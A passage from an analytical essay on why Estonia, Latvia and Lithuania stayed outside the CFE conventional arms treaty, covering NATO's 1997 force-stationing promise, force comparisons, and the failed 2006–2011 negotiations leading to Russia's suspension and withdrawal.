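The connection was much closer in substance. Article I of the adapted treaty would allow a party's weapons on another party's territory only with the host's explicit consent or under a United Nations Security Council resolution. Dunay finds it curious that people rarely pointed out that Russia's forces in Moldova violated the consent rule, even if they no longer had weapons that the treaty counted. The rule had particular meaning for the Baltic states because in 1992 the members of the OSCE, then called the CSCE, had called for the withdrawal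 of foreign forces stationed on Baltic territory without the required consent.

Separatist forces in Transnistria, Abkhazia and South Ossetia also held treaty-limited weapons that inspectors could not reach. The Eurasia Daily Monitor, whose articles are openly hostile to Moscow's position, argued that ratification would be a farce while the weapons remained there. The objection was reasonable despite its tone, because Russia was complaining about a possible grey area in Estonia while actual ones persisted in Moldova and Georgia, which both belonged to the treaty.

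Russia was also inconsistent about whether political promises were part of the adapted treaty. In January 2003 the Russian spokesman Yakovenko said that the agreements with Georgia and Moldova had no bearing on the treaty. The next month, when Polish newspapers reported that the United States might move bases from Germany to Poland, he cited NATO's political statements on stationing forces and called such obligations "an integral part" of the adapted treaty. In March 2004 he said that Russia was checking NATO's plan to station four fighters in Lithuania against the documents of the adapted treaty, according to the Acronym Institute (2004). By the same reasoning, the treaty package surely included Russia's promises to Georgia and Moldova.

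#### Dunay's doubts about NATO's position

Dunay accepted only part of the linkage. He thought Chechnya was no longer a good reason to delay, since Russia appeared to be within its limits there. In Moldova, the weapons counted under the treaty were gone, and he thought it wrong to hold up a European treaty until the Transnistrian conflict was resolved, since Moscow was not solely to blame for it. He found the withdrawals inseparable from the treaty only in Georgia. He also suspected that one state, evidently the United States, was using the conditions to contain Russia.

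Dunay therefore recommended that NATO's members begin to ratify first, as a reward for what Russia had already done. Ratification in so many countries would take years, during which they could still press Russia to finish. He acknowledged that the main risk was that Georgia and Moldova might be the last states holding out. They would then face the pressure to ratify, and Russia would have less reason to leave.

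His proposal would not necessarily have opened the treaty to the Baltic states either, because Georgia's parliament would still have been waiting for Russia to keep its promises. NATO could have removed its own obstacle but left Georgia's in place, whereas a Russian withdrawal would have removed both.

The claim that Russia could have closed the gap is mostly right. Russia could have met the stated conditions of NATO, Georgia and Moldova, which looks like a modest concession beside the danger it said it saw in the Baltic region. It could not have guaranteed that every parliament would then ratify, or that the Baltic states would accept ceilings low enough to satisfy it. But if Russia had fully withdrawn, which it never did, the NATO governments would have had to ratify or explain publicly why not.

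### Did the Baltic states want to join?

The governments' promises required nothing of them while the adapted agreement was stalled, so the value of those promises is open to question. Several came with a condition about national interests, which a government could have used to refuse almost any terms. Dunay was still urging the new NATO members to decide in advance how many weapons they wanted and how much room to leave for allies. None of the statements in the table included a figure or offered the interim restraint that Russia's delegate Vladislav Chernov had requested in July 2002.

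The Baltic states also needed the treaty less than they had in 1996. Lachowski notes that they saw their bilateral arrangements with Russia as a partial substitute for it. They had earlier feared that joining the treaty might harm their chances of entering NATO. That fear faded as the Prague summit approached, but once they were in the alliance they had little reason to hurry.

They would still gain inspection rights and a vote if they eventually joined. Raimundas Lopata, the director of the Lithuanian Institute of Foreign Relations, told RFE/RL that Lithuania would sign because the treaty would strengthen its own security, but that it would decide when to sign itself, not on Moscow's orders. He added that the country's future role in NATO was still too uncertain for it to "simply sit down and sign".

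NATO would probably also have pushed the Baltic states to join. Aleksandr Pikaev, who edited a journal on nuclear proliferation at the Carnegie Moscow Center, pointed out that the allies did not want different security zones within the alliance. He said it would be absurd for Poland to have limits and Lithuania none. The NATO Council later declared its support for new accessions. In the OSCE's *Statement by the Delegation of Greece*, the Baltic states and Slovenia also joined the other 22 allies in supporting the adapted agreement's "early entry into force".

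The Baltic governments probably meant to join, but on favorable terms and without urgency. Their public position hardly changed between 2002 and May 2007, when they were still expected to sign once the agreement took effect. If it had, they would have found it hard to break a promise that their allies had endorsed, though they would probably have asked for a higher limit on tanks than Russia wanted.

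## Whether the uncovered territory changed the military balance

For ten years after Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO, the alliance kept almost no heavy weapons there, although no treaty limited what it could send. It began sending ground forces regularly only after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and Germany is now building up a brigade in Lithuania. In the first decade, the gap in the CFE Treaty was more a potential danger to Russia than an actual one. NATO had promised in 1997 not to station large forces in its new member states, but the promise was not legally binding, and the two sides never agreed on what counted as large.

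### Weapons on each side around 2002

The table shows the ground equipment Lachowski lists for the period when NATO invited the Baltic states to join. A dash marks an entry he leaves blank.

| | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | – | 23 | 18 |
| Latvia | 3 | – | 54 |
| Lithuania | – | 53 | 42 |
| Russia, Leningrad Military District | 320 | 103 | 690 |
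| Russia, Kaliningrad | 811 | 865 | 345 |

The Baltic figures come from the three governments' own reports, and Estonia's are a year older than the others. The Russian figures come from *The Military Balance*, a yearbook of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The combined Baltic totals are minimums because some entries are blank. The blanks for tanks almost certainly mean zero, but Latvia may have had some armoured vehicles that the list omits. Lachowski also gives no Baltic figures for combat aircraft or attack helicopters.

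The missing entries hardly affect the comparison. Even several dozen unlisted vehicles would have been few compared with the 811 tanks in Kaliningrad, a region of about 15,000 square kilometres. By comparison, the adapted agreement allowed the United Kingdom 843 tanks in the entire treaty area.

Russia also had fewer weapons near the Baltic border than the treaty allowed. The 1996 decision let it keep up to 600 armoured combat vehicles in Pskov oblast. In 2002, the whole Leningrad Military District, which included Pskov, had 103. If that figure is complete, Russia had left most of the disputed allowance unused.

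Dunay concluded that the imbalance favoured Russia so clearly that there was no military need for arms control in the Baltic states. He thought Russian officials knew that an argument based on numbers would not convince anyone, so they made Baltic accession part of a wider political settlement. In November 2002 the foreign ministry's spokesman, Alexander Yakovenko, raised accession together with the rights of Russia's "compatriots" in the three countries.

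Russia's official case concerned allied forces rather than the Baltic states' own armies. The 22 treaty parties that belonged to NATO after 2004 together had more than 16,000 tanks at the start of 2003. A few hundred of those tanks in Estonia and Latvia would have changed the local balance considerably, and they would not have counted under the CFE Treaty.

### NATO's promise of 1997

NATO's governing council made the promise on 14 March 1997, when the alliance was preparing to admit its first members from the former Warsaw Pact. A week later Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin met in Helsinki. According to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), Yeltsin said that Russia feared a build-up of permanently stationed NATO combat forces near its borders. Clinton replied that the alliance contemplated no such build-up, and Yeltsin said that Russia would show similar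 restraint in its deployments in Europe.

NATO repeated the promise in the NATO–Russia Founding Act, which the two sides signed in Paris on 27 May 1997. It said that "in the current and foreseeable security environment" it would defend its members by relying on the ability to reinforce them, rather than on "additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces".

Nearly every word of this leaves some room for interpretation:

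- "Additional" exempts forces that were already in place.
- "Permanent" leaves open how to treat units that serve for a few months and then hand over to others.
- "Substantial" has no number attached.
- "Combat" excludes headquarters, depots and training staff.
- The opening phrase lets NATO argue that the promise lapses if the security environment changes.

The act also says that NATO will need adequate infrastructure and may send reinforcements against a threat of aggression. It therefore allowed the airfields and ports in the Baltic states that worried Russian officials. NATO's summary adds that the act gives neither side a veto over the other and does not make any new member a second-class ally.

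The promise was not legally binding, as Deni (2017) points out in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. Russia could complain if NATO broke it, but had no right to data or inspections to check compliance. According to Dunay, a NATO statement of December 1998 made the promise slightly more specific by referring to "ground or air" combat forces.

The promise was made with Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in mind, so it was not obvious that it would also apply to the Baltic states. NATO and Russia reaffirmed the assurances at their Rome summit on 28 May 2002. The American statement of that October extended them to future members, so the promise was already in place when the Baltic states joined the alliance.

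### What counted as "substantial"

NATO and Russia never formally agreed on what the term meant, according to Dyner, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2018), in *How Russian Violations of the 1997 Founding Act Influence NATO-Russia Relations*, an analysis for the Polish Institute of International Affairs. They came close once, in the talks on the adapted agreement, when Russia suggested a limit of one brigade (usually up to 5,000 soldiers) in each new member state and the allies indirectly accepted it. Ten years later Russia proposed a much lower limit.

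The most detailed Russian definition is in a draft treaty that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov presented to the NATO–Russia Council in December 2009. *The 2009 Lavrov Treaty* (Nassauer 2016) quotes the relevant clause. The table shows it beside the earlier readings by Dunay, Lachowski, and Dyner and colleagues.

| Date | Government | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–1999 | Russia | NATO may station up to one brigade in each new member state |
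| February 2003 | Russia | The promises rule out moving American bases and heavy weapons from Germany to Poland |
| 2007 | United States | Forces smaller than a brigade are not substantial |
| 2008–2009 | Russia | NATO may station one brigade in total across all its new member states |
| December 2009 | Russia, in the draft treaty | Forces are substantial if they amount to a brigade or an air wing, or include more than 41 tanks, 188 armoured combat vehicles, 90 pieces of artillery, 24 combat aircraft or 24 attack helicopters |

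The American interpretation arose from a dispute about Bulgaria and Romania. Lachowski reports that Russia expected 5,000 American troops in each country, while the United States planned to rotate parts of one brigade from Germany through both. In June 2007 Russia proposed that the two sides submit a common definition by 1 October 2008, but they did not produce one.

The 2009 draft set a threshold of 41 tanks, about a quarter of the 153 that the adapted agreement allowed in a basic temporary deployment, so a single tank battalion could have exceeded it. Any stay of more than 42 days in a calendar year would have counted as permanent, which would have ruled out most rotations. NATO could have exceeded the limits to meet a threat only if every party to the treaty, including Russia, consented.

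Nassauer, who relies on leaked American cables for what happened next, regrets that NATO never seriously discussed the draft. He considers its main proposal, a duty to consult in a crisis, sensible. The allies were then extending Eagle Guardian, a defence plan for Poland, to the Baltic states, and some saw the draft as an attempt to stop this. Others wanted to keep their freedom to invite reinforcements, and a third group feared losing a means of pressing Russia to meet its obligations under the adapted agreement.

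The veto alone was reason enough to refuse the draft, since Estonia would have needed Russia's permission to receive a brigade for protection against Russia. But the veto does not explain why NATO did not counter with a higher threshold and no veto. A limit of one brigade per country would have matched Russia's own reading of 1999 and would not have prevented anything the allies were planning to do in 2009.

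After 2014 each side used the vagueness differently. RFE/RL reported that NATO called its rotating units in the east "persistent" rather than "permanent" and said they fell below the threshold of "substantial", while Russian officials complained that the alliance had never told them what the threshold was. NATO had not given them a formal definition, but Russian negotiators had themselves suggested a brigade, so they had a reasonable idea of the scale NATO had in mind.

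### What data exchanges and inspections could show

Baltic territory was outside the CFE Treaty, but Russia could still inspect it under the Vienna Document, which applied to the three countries as it did to Russia. Several smaller arrangements supplemented the Vienna Document.

| Arrangement | What it offered | What it could not do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document | Yearly data on forces, notice of large exercises, a few inspections and visits | Limit forces, or reveal exercises below the reporting threshold | Still exists, but Russia stopped supplying its yearly data after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
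| Lithuanian–Russian exchange of notes | Extra Lithuanian insight into Kaliningrad, in return for similar access | Limit forces, or help Estonia and Latvia | Russia suspended it in 2014 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Photographs from observation flights | Show what was inside buildings, or follow units between flights | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |

The Vienna Document's main weakness was its thresholds. States had to announce exercises of more than 9,000 troops in advance and invite observers to those of more than 13,000. Dyner and colleagues accuse Russia of splitting large exercises to stay below these numbers. Russia reported 12,700 troops for the exercise Zapad ("West") in 2017. They put the total at 60,000 to 70,000 Russian and Belarusian troops, including those in related manoeuvres held at the same time. Russia also held many exercises without warning, including about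 30 in its Western Military District in 2017.

The notification thresholds left less military activity hidden on the NATO side because NATO had less to hide. An allied unit of 1,000 soldiers in Latvia was far too small to require notice of an exercise, but NATO publicised the unit to deter Russia.

The Lithuanian arrangement was more useful for its size, because Kaliningrad had more than two-thirds of the Russian tanks in the region. Lachowski writes that the Baltic states' bilateral measures with Russia went further than the Vienna Document. In 1998 Finland and Sweden also proposed more voluntary visits among ten countries around the Baltic Sea. But these measures depended on good relations and were least useful when relations were bad. Dyner and colleagues report that Russia also restricted Open Skies flights over Kaliningrad.

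If the Baltic states had joined the CFE Treaty, Russia would have had much better information about allied forces there. But after December 2007 Russia refused to exchange the treaty's data or accept its inspections, giving up the same kind of information about the rest of Europe that it lacked about the Baltic states.

### What each side deployed

NATO's first deployment to the Baltic states, in March 2004, was four fighter aircraft at Šiauliai in Lithuania. The Baltic states had no fighters of their own, and the allies have taken turns patrolling their airspace ever since. In 2014 the allies added a second base, at Ämari in Estonia. CFE membership would not have prevented these deployments, because the adapted treaty set territorial ceilings only for ground equipment. The fighters would have counted only against the national ceilings of the countries that sent them.

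The table sets NATO's deployments beside Russia's. Most of the Russian details up to 2018 come from Dyner and colleagues.

| Period | NATO in the Baltic states | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2013 | Four fighters; visiting troops for exercises, but no standing ground combat force | War with Georgia in 2008; an exercise in 2009 whose scenario included an attack on Poland and the Baltic states |
| 2014–2016 | More fighters; small ground units in rotation | Annexation of Crimea; missile deployments in Kaliningrad; three new divisions in western and southern Russia |
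| 2017–2021 | Three battlegroups of about 1,000 soldiers each | Zapad 2017 and frequent exercises without notice |
| 2022–2026 | Larger battlegroups, a multinational brigade in Latvia and the German brigade in Lithuania | Full-scale invasion of Ukraine, using units from Pskov and Kaliningrad among others |

The first ground units arrived in 2014, mainly to show solidarity. The Heritage Foundation's *Preempting Further Russian Aggression Against Europe* contrasts them with the significant combat units that would have been needed to deter Russia. At a summit in Wales that September, the allies agreed to maintain a continuous presence of rotating forces. In Warsaw in July 2016, they decided to send four battlegroups, one to each Baltic state and one to Poland, which arrived in 2017. Britain leads the one in Estonia, Canada the one in Latvia and Germany the one in Lithuania. An American armoured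 brigade also began rotating through the region, with its units spread from the Baltic states to Bulgaria.

The four battlegroups together had about 4,000 soldiers. Dyner and colleagues point out that this was less than one brigade, and so within even Russia's stricter reading from 2008 and 2009. But they count only soldiers and do not say whether the battlegroups stayed below the draft treaty's 41-tank limit. The deployment would certainly have exceeded the draft's 42-day limit. The NATO Defense College's *New Research Division Publication* (2016), which summarises a historical study by William Alberque, also concludes that none of the measures announced in Wales or Warsaw approached the thresholds of the 1997 promise.

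Germany offered to station a brigade in Lithuania in June 2023 and formally launched it in the spring of 2025. About 4,800 soldiers and 200 civilian staff are to live there, many with their families, instead of rotating every few months. The brigade is still building up at the end of 2026, and Germany plans to have it fully ready in 2027. NATO can hardly describe this presence as merely "persistent", and its size meets the threshold of one brigade that both sides once used.

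Russia's most important changes before 2022 were in quality and readiness. Dyner and colleagues list S-400 air defence missiles, coastal defence missiles and Iskander ballistic missiles in Kaliningrad, along with ships carrying cruise missiles with an estimated range of up to 2,500 kilometres. The treaty counted none of these, so Russia could have become much more dangerous to the Baltic states while staying within every CFE limit. Two of the three new divisions were in the Western Military District, but that district also bordered Ukraine, so they were not necessarily aimed at the Baltic states.

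Since 2022, Russia has sent many of the troops normally based near the Baltic states to fight in Ukraine, where they have suffered heavy losses. It has also reorganised its forces in the Baltic region and restored a separate Leningrad Military District in 2024. Russia has not published a detailed count of its weapons in the region, so an exact comparison with the 2002 figures is not possible.

### How dangerous the gap was

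NATO's restraint in the first decade after the Baltic states joined is the best evidence that the gap in treaty coverage was tolerable. NATO could legally have based hundreds of tanks in Estonia from the day it joined, but it sent only four aircraft, to Lithuania. If the allies had wanted to use the Baltic states as a base for attacking Russia, they probably would not have waited ten years to send a battalion.

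This does not prove that the 1997 promise held them back. After the Cold War, NATO concentrated on operations outside its own territory, and European governments were cutting their armies. They probably would not have wanted to station tanks in Latvia even without the promise. The promise was tested only after 2014, when Poland and the Baltic states asked for permanent forces. Dyner and colleagues report that it was then a main argument within the alliance against such forces, and that the small size of the battlegroups reflected some allies' fear of abandoning it.

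Many in the region thought the effect was harmful. Deni argued in 2017 that keeping commitments made to Russia twenty years earlier risked undermining stability in Europe. Boston, Johnson and colleagues (2018) found that even after the battlegroups and the American brigade had arrived, Russia could quickly seize the Baltic states and then try to keep them by threatening to escalate. By this assessment, after more than a decade without treaty limits, NATO still could not securely defend the Baltic states, let alone launch a surprise attack.

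Russian officials were nevertheless right that NATO could one day deploy forces on this territory without breaking any legal limit, and NATO later did. The ten quiet years did not guarantee that the promise would hold, because it depended on how each side judged the security environment. An analyst in Moscow who argued in 2004 that only a binding ceiling would last could cite the German brigade as confirmation.

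The CFE Treaty was meant to prevent surprise attacks, but NATO's deployments were slow and public. The battlegroups arrived about a year after the decision in Warsaw, and the German brigade will have taken about four years from the first offer to full readiness. In 2007, Khramchikhin dismissed Russian talk of a surprise attack as unrealistic, and the pace of these deployments supports his view.

The order of events also weakens Russia's case. Each increase in NATO's presence followed a Russian use of force against Ukraine, first in 2014 and then in 2022. Russia's 2014 military doctrine treats NATO's deployments in the east as one of the main threats to the country, and Russian officials present their own build-up as a response. Dyner and colleagues counter that Russia was modernising its army and moving offensive weapons towards NATO's borders well before the allies decided to reinforce the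 region. They write from a Polish point of view, but the dates support them. NATO had no standing ground force in the Baltic states in 2013, the year before Russia annexed Crimea.

The missing limits made later deployments easier but did not cause them. If Russia had not attacked Ukraine, NATO would probably have left the territory nearly empty of troops for much longer. Russian planners could not have known this in 2004, and it was reasonable for them to want a firm ceiling. But they were wrong to describe the gap as if it had already changed the military balance.

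### Whether a covered Lithuania could have hosted the German brigade

The table uses the ceilings Bolving proposed for Lithuania in 2001 to test what a treaty limit would have changed. It adds a brigade the size of a basic temporary deployment (153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 pieces of artillery) first to the weapons Lithuania had in 2002, and then to the most it could have owned under Bolving's national ceilings.

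| | Territorial ceiling | Lithuania's 2002 weapons plus a brigade | Lithuania's full national ceiling plus a brigade | Limit with a basic temporary deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 250 | 153 | 353 | 403 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 300 | 294 | 491 | 541 |
| Artillery | 500 | 182 | 540 | 640 |

With an army as small as it had in 2002, Lithuania could have hosted the brigade permanently, with room for only six more armoured combat vehicles. If Lithuania had bought all the equipment it was entitled to, adding the brigade would have exceeded the ceiling in all three categories. Germany could then have sent the brigade as a basic temporary deployment. This would have been legal because such deployments had no maximum length, but calling the brigade temporary would have been awkward because its soldiers were moving in with their families.

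The actual brigade has fewer tanks than the one in the table. Its plan includes an armoured infantry battalion, the multinational battlegroup already in Lithuania and one German tank battalion, which normally has 44 tanks. Even if Lithuania had bought all 200 tanks Bolving allowed it, there would have been room for 50 allied tanks, enough for the German battalion's but few of the battlegroup's. Armoured combat vehicles would have been harder to fit in, because there would also have been room for only 50 of those.

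Bolving's ceilings would therefore have permitted roughly what NATO has done in Lithuania so far but prevented a much larger build-up. Two full brigades would have had 306 tanks, more than the territorial ceiling even if Lithuania had owned none. Germany and Lithuania would also have had to report the brigade's equipment and location, and Russia could have sent inspectors to check. The reports and inspections would have been worth more to Russia than the ceiling itself, as long as it was still providing its own data and accepting inspections in return.

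The flank status that Lachowski suggested would not have affected the deployment of one brigade, since it still allowed basic temporary deployments. A freeze at 2002 levels, one possibility in his hard-line scenario, would have prevented the brigade from being stationed permanently. Lithuania's entire allowance would then have been 53 armoured combat vehicles and 42 artillery pieces, all of them its own.

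## Why the gap was never closed and whether it brought the treaty down

When Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in December 2007, the only combat forces NATO had based in the Baltic states were four fighter aircraft. Russia still listed the three countries' absence from the treaty among its reasons, and when it withdrew in 2023, the first reason it gave was that some NATO members were outside the treaty. From 2006 to 2011, diplomats discussed several plans that would have brought the Baltic states under limits. All failed, mainly because of disputes over Russian forces in Georgia and Moldova and the limits on Russia's own flank regions, rather than the proposed Baltic limits.

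### Russia's proposal of 2006

At the treaty's third review conference, which ended in Vienna on 2 June 2006, Russia asked the parties to apply the adapted agreement provisionally, before their parliaments had ratified it, as they had done with the original treaty for almost four months in 1992. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor, under the Russian draft provisional application would start in October 2006 and the agreement would enter into force in 2007. The draft also included a call for the parties to "discuss the possibility of accession of new participants".

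The Baltic states would have gained talks but no ceilings, and NATO members would have had to give up their condition for ratifying. A few delegations wanted to soften that condition, and Germany offered a compromise text, which Russia rejected. Perhaps the text still linked ratification to the withdrawals, or perhaps Russia expected better terms later.

### The conference of June 2007

In April 2007 President Vladimir Putin proposed to consider suspending the treaty until every NATO member had ratified the adapted agreement. A month later Russia called an extraordinary conference, the first in the treaty's history, which met in Vienna from 12 to 15 June. Its delegation brought a timetable, summarised here from Lachowski:

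| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2007 | The six NATO members in the Eastern group move to the Western group; the Baltic states take part as members of that group; ratification of the adapted agreement begins |
| 1 January 2008 | The Western group adjusts its members' limits and makes room for the Baltic states within its total |
| 1 March 2008 | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accede to the treaty |
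| 15 June 2008 | The Western group adjusts its ceilings under the adapted agreement; the parties decide to drop the flank limits; the last ratifications arrive |
| 1 July 2008 | Provisional application begins if the agreement is not yet in force; talks start on terms for new members |
| 1 October 2008 | Russia and the Western group submit a draft definition of "substantial combat forces" |

In March 2008 the Baltic states would have joined the 1990 treaty, since the adapted agreement would not yet have applied. Russia now specified which group they would belong to. The overall numbers were manageable because the 22 allies in the treaty held fewer tanks than the Western limit and could have given up their surplus entitlements without scrapping any tanks.

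The flank zone was harder because moving Bulgaria and Romania to the Western group would have put that group well over its flank limit in October 2007, more than eight months before the parties were due to drop the limit. The timetable also contained no step on Georgia or Moldova, so NATO members would have had to ratify without the Russian withdrawals they had been demanding for years, and Russia would also have been freed from its flank limits.

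The allies proposed three further meetings instead, the first of which would have examined how new states could join. NATO counted 25 of the 30 parties in favour, but Russia was not among them, and the conference ended without a final document. Anatoly Antonov, who led the Russian delegation, called the response "fine, polite, elegant lip service", according to World Politics Review. He had some reason to complain, since Russia had asked for dates rather than meetings. But he also told reporters that Russia found the restriction on moving forces inside its own borders especially intolerable.

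### The suspension

Antonov had said that Russia might suspend the treaty if nothing changed for another year. Four weeks later, on 13 July, Putin signed a decree suspending it from 12 December. Russia's ambassador in Geneva circulated the foreign ministry's explanation in *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative* (Loshchinin, 2007). The ministry called the treaty "hopelessly outdated". It first raised the end of the Warsaw Pact, the limits on weapons within Russia, the delay in ratification and NATO's excess over its old limits, then gave one sentence to the new NATO members outside the treaty.

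Russia gave the point more prominence in its formal notice. *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, summarises six "exceptional circumstances", including the absence of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania from the treaty. The summary does not include American missile defence or Russia's own flank limits, although Russian negotiators later treated the flank limits as decisive.

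Slovenia was in the same legal position as the Baltic states, but Russia seemed to overlook it. According to a leaked cable from US Embassy Ljubljana (2007), a Slovenian official named Slapnicar told American diplomats that a Russian note on the treaty listed the three Baltic states but left out Slovenia. If Russia had objected to all NATO territory outside the treaty, Slovenia would have belonged on the list. The omission suggests that Russia's concern was territory on its border. It could also have been carelessness, since Slapnicar noted that Putin had said "Slovakia" when he meant Slovenia.

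Putin complained on 25 July that the Baltic states "have not signed the amended treaty at all", as RFE/RL (2007) reported. They could not sign it because it was not yet open to them. On 7 November, when the State Duma voted for the suspension, General Yury Baluyevsky, chief of the general staff, told its members that the three countries were rapidly building up their forces and staying out of the treaty. The Baltic Times' *Russia blames Baltics for its CFE pullout* (2007) reports that Baltic leaders swiftly criticized the speech.

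The treaty allows withdrawal but does not provide for suspension. Russia argued that the right to withdraw includes a lesser right to suspend, which the United States disputed. Russia stopped accepting inspections and said it was no longer bound by limits on numbers but had no plans for a massive build-up on its borders. This made the original problem worse, because in practice the treaty no longer restrained either side of the Baltic border. Alexander Khramchikhin, the Russian analyst who had opposed leaving the treaty that May, wrote in August that the "grey zones" were not worth abandoning it over. According to Lachowski, Khramchikhin calculated that without the treaty NATO could, if it wanted, go from being two to three times as strong as Russia to 10 to 15 times as strong.

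### The American plan and the meeting at Bad Saarow

The decree led to the most serious attempt to close the gap. From July to September 2007 the United States developed a plan of "parallel actions", in which NATO members would move towards ratification as Russia took agreed steps on Georgia and Moldova. The aim was to bring the adapted agreement into force by the summer of 2008. American diplomats presented the plan at an informal meeting in Bad Saarow, near Berlin, from 30 September to 3 October. All 30 parties attended, along with the three Baltic states and Slovenia.

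NATO's *NAC Statement on CFE*, issued in March 2008, sets out what would follow once Russia and the alliance agreed on the package:

- NATO and Russia would urge all parties to promise politically to observe the adapted agreement's ceilings until it entered into force.
- The four NATO members outside the treaty would publicly repeat that they were ready to apply as soon as they could. After consulting their allies, they would be "open to discussions" with all parties, including Russia, on the conditions.
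- NATO and Russia would define "substantial combat forces".
- After entry into force, the parties would review the agreement and consider changing the ceilings.

Russia could therefore have started discussing Baltic ceilings before the three states could apply, but it would have had no guarantee of the result.

According to Lachowski, the parties at Bad Saarow could not overcome two obstacles: their disagreement over what the Istanbul commitments required and Russia's insistence on lifting the flank limits. Baltic accession was not one of these obstacles, even though the governments concerned attended. Lithuania had told its allies that year that the Baltic states would still join, according to a leaked cable from the US Mission to NATO (2007). Slovenia hoped to discuss national ceilings within NATO in the first quarter of 2008.

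Vidovic, a Slovenian official, also worried that some parties would not ratify the agreement if Russia kept trying to abolish the flank regime, according to a second cable from the US Embassy Ljubljana (2007). Without those ratifications, the agreement would never have opened to new members. Russia was also asking the Baltic states to join while trying to remove one of their main reasons for joining, the limits on Russian forces next to Estonia and Latvia. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that publishes Lachowski's work, thought states waiting to join would be unwilling to enter a treaty rewritten to suit one party.

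Russia cautiously welcomed the parts of the package on accession, force levels and "substantial combat forces", but rejected the conditions on Georgia and Moldova. In December 2008 its foreign ministry spokesman, Andrei Nesterenko, said that Russia was expected to take concrete steps in exchange for "rather abstract promises", according to the Acronym Institute's *Russian Foreign Minister Spokesperson on NATO and the CFE Treaty* (2008). This was a fair description of the promise on the Baltic question, because being open to discussions committed a government to very little.

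By then Russia had fought its August 2008 war with Georgia. Before the war, American officials regarded the Gudauta base as the last unresolved issue there. Afterwards Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states and stationed several thousand troops in them. NATO still regarded both regions as Georgian, so the troops were there without the host's consent, which the adapted agreement required. An article in the Moscow journal Russia in Global Affairs described the advance into Georgia and the recognition as apparently "the final nail in the coffin" of the treaty.

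### What Russia asked for in private

Two leaked American cables show what the negotiators spent their time on after the war. They give only the American side, but they were internal reports written to inform colleagues and allies.

Antonov met Daniel Fried, a US assistant secretary of state, in Geneva on 17 December 2008 for more than five hours. According to the US State Department's *CFE* (2008), Antonov wanted the terms for Baltic accession settled as part of the package rather than after the adapted agreement entered into force. When he complained about allied equipment in the Baltic states, the Americans retorted, "four aircraft!" Fried added that the United States had 90 tanks in Europe, against a treaty limit of about 4,000.

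The detailed discussion covered Georgia, the flank limits and Russia's return to the treaty. Antonov asked Fried to tell the incoming Obama administration that there would "never be a deal" unless the limits on where Russia could put forces on its own territory disappeared. He interrupted the conversation three times to repeat this, and cited Putin's strong personal views.

Antonov also defended Baluyevsky's proposal to extend the flank zone to all Russian territory in the treaty area, pointing out that Russia would then have to accept the zone's restrictions on temporary deployments and on raising ceilings. Jennifer Laurendeau, an American treaty expert, answered that these restrictions hardly mattered, because Russia's overall ceiling far exceeded the forces of every neighbour. The Americans also objected to the timing, because they doubted that Turkey or the United States could ratify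 the adapted agreement if there was already a deal to change one of its core limits.

Antonov offered a possible substitute for the flank limits. He thought Russia would probably keep its 1999 promises of restraint in Pskov and Kaliningrad without them, and might consider similar promises in the south. Russia was thus prepared to replace legal limits on its own forces with political promises, but it insisted on binding ceilings for the Baltic states.

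Antonov met Rose Gottemoeller, Fried's successor in the talks, in June 2009. The US State Department's *June 3 U.S.-Russia CFE Meeting* (2009) lists provisional application, the flank limits, Moldova and Georgia as the four core issues. On provisional application, Antonov said that the allies had needed less than nine months to ratify the entry of Albania and Croatia into NATO, so they could ratify the adapted agreement in six if they wanted to. He raised the Baltic states only as a legal precedent for dropping Russia's flank limits. He argued that the parties had removed the Baltic states from the treaty area in 1991 through a chairman's statement, and that dropping the limits was no more momentous.

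### The talks among 36 states

In June 2010 NATO members proposed a new framework for conventional arms control. The United States suggested talks among 36 states, with the 30 parties to the treaty and the six NATO members then outside it taking part on equal terms. The six were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia. The negotiators left "CFE" out of the name of the talks, apparently so that disputes over the old treaty would not delay a new agreement, according to Lachowski's *Conventional arms control and military confidence building* (2011).

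Some delegations had legal and procedural doubts about including the six, and Russia put the status of states outside the treaty on a list of more than a dozen questions. But many parties were flexible when they met that November and December, and Western delegations found Russia's draft constructive. If the talks had succeeded, the Baltic states would have helped write the new rules and would not have needed an accession procedure.

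The talks stopped in May 2011. Collina reports in *CFE Treaty Talks Stall* that Russia could not accept the principle of host-country consent, or agree to resume compliance with the old treaty while the talks continued. Officials told Collina that Russia's negotiators would have needed new instructions from senior leaders, who did not consider the treaty a high enough priority to issue them. Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, told RFE/RL that the effort "really foundered" over Georgia. A separate Russian–American dispute over missile defence had also slowed the talks early in 2011.

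NATO members kept sending Russia their treaty data for almost four years after it stopped complying. On 22 November 2011 the United States stopped exchanging data with Russia and accepting Russian inspections. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation* reports that Washington would still observe the treaty's limits, meet its obligations to all the other parties, and resume full compliance if Russia did. The other allies followed on 22 and 29 November, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *US, NATO Acknowledge Russian Kill of CFE Treaty*. After that, Russia lacked treaty data on NATO forces in Germany and Poland as well as in the Baltic states.

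### Russia's withdrawal and the later suspensions

In March 2015, a year after annexing Crimea, Russia stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group. Belarus has represented Russia's interests there since, according to the TASS article *Russia's final withdrawal from CFE Treaty to take place on November 7*.

By then Russia was objecting to more than the missing limits. In December 2021, two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it proposed an agreement under which the countries that belonged to NATO in May 1997 would station no forces elsewhere in Europe beyond those already there then. Allied troops deployed since that date would have had to leave Poland and Romania, which were in the CFE Treaty, as well as the Baltic states.

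Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023. Joint Forces' *North Atlantic Council Statement on Russia’s withdrawal* (2023) reprints the foreign ministry's explanation, which gave three main grounds:

- New states had joined NATO without joining the treaty or moving to the Western group, and older members had deployed weapons on their territory.
- NATO members had not ratified the adapted agreement or lowered their ceilings under it.
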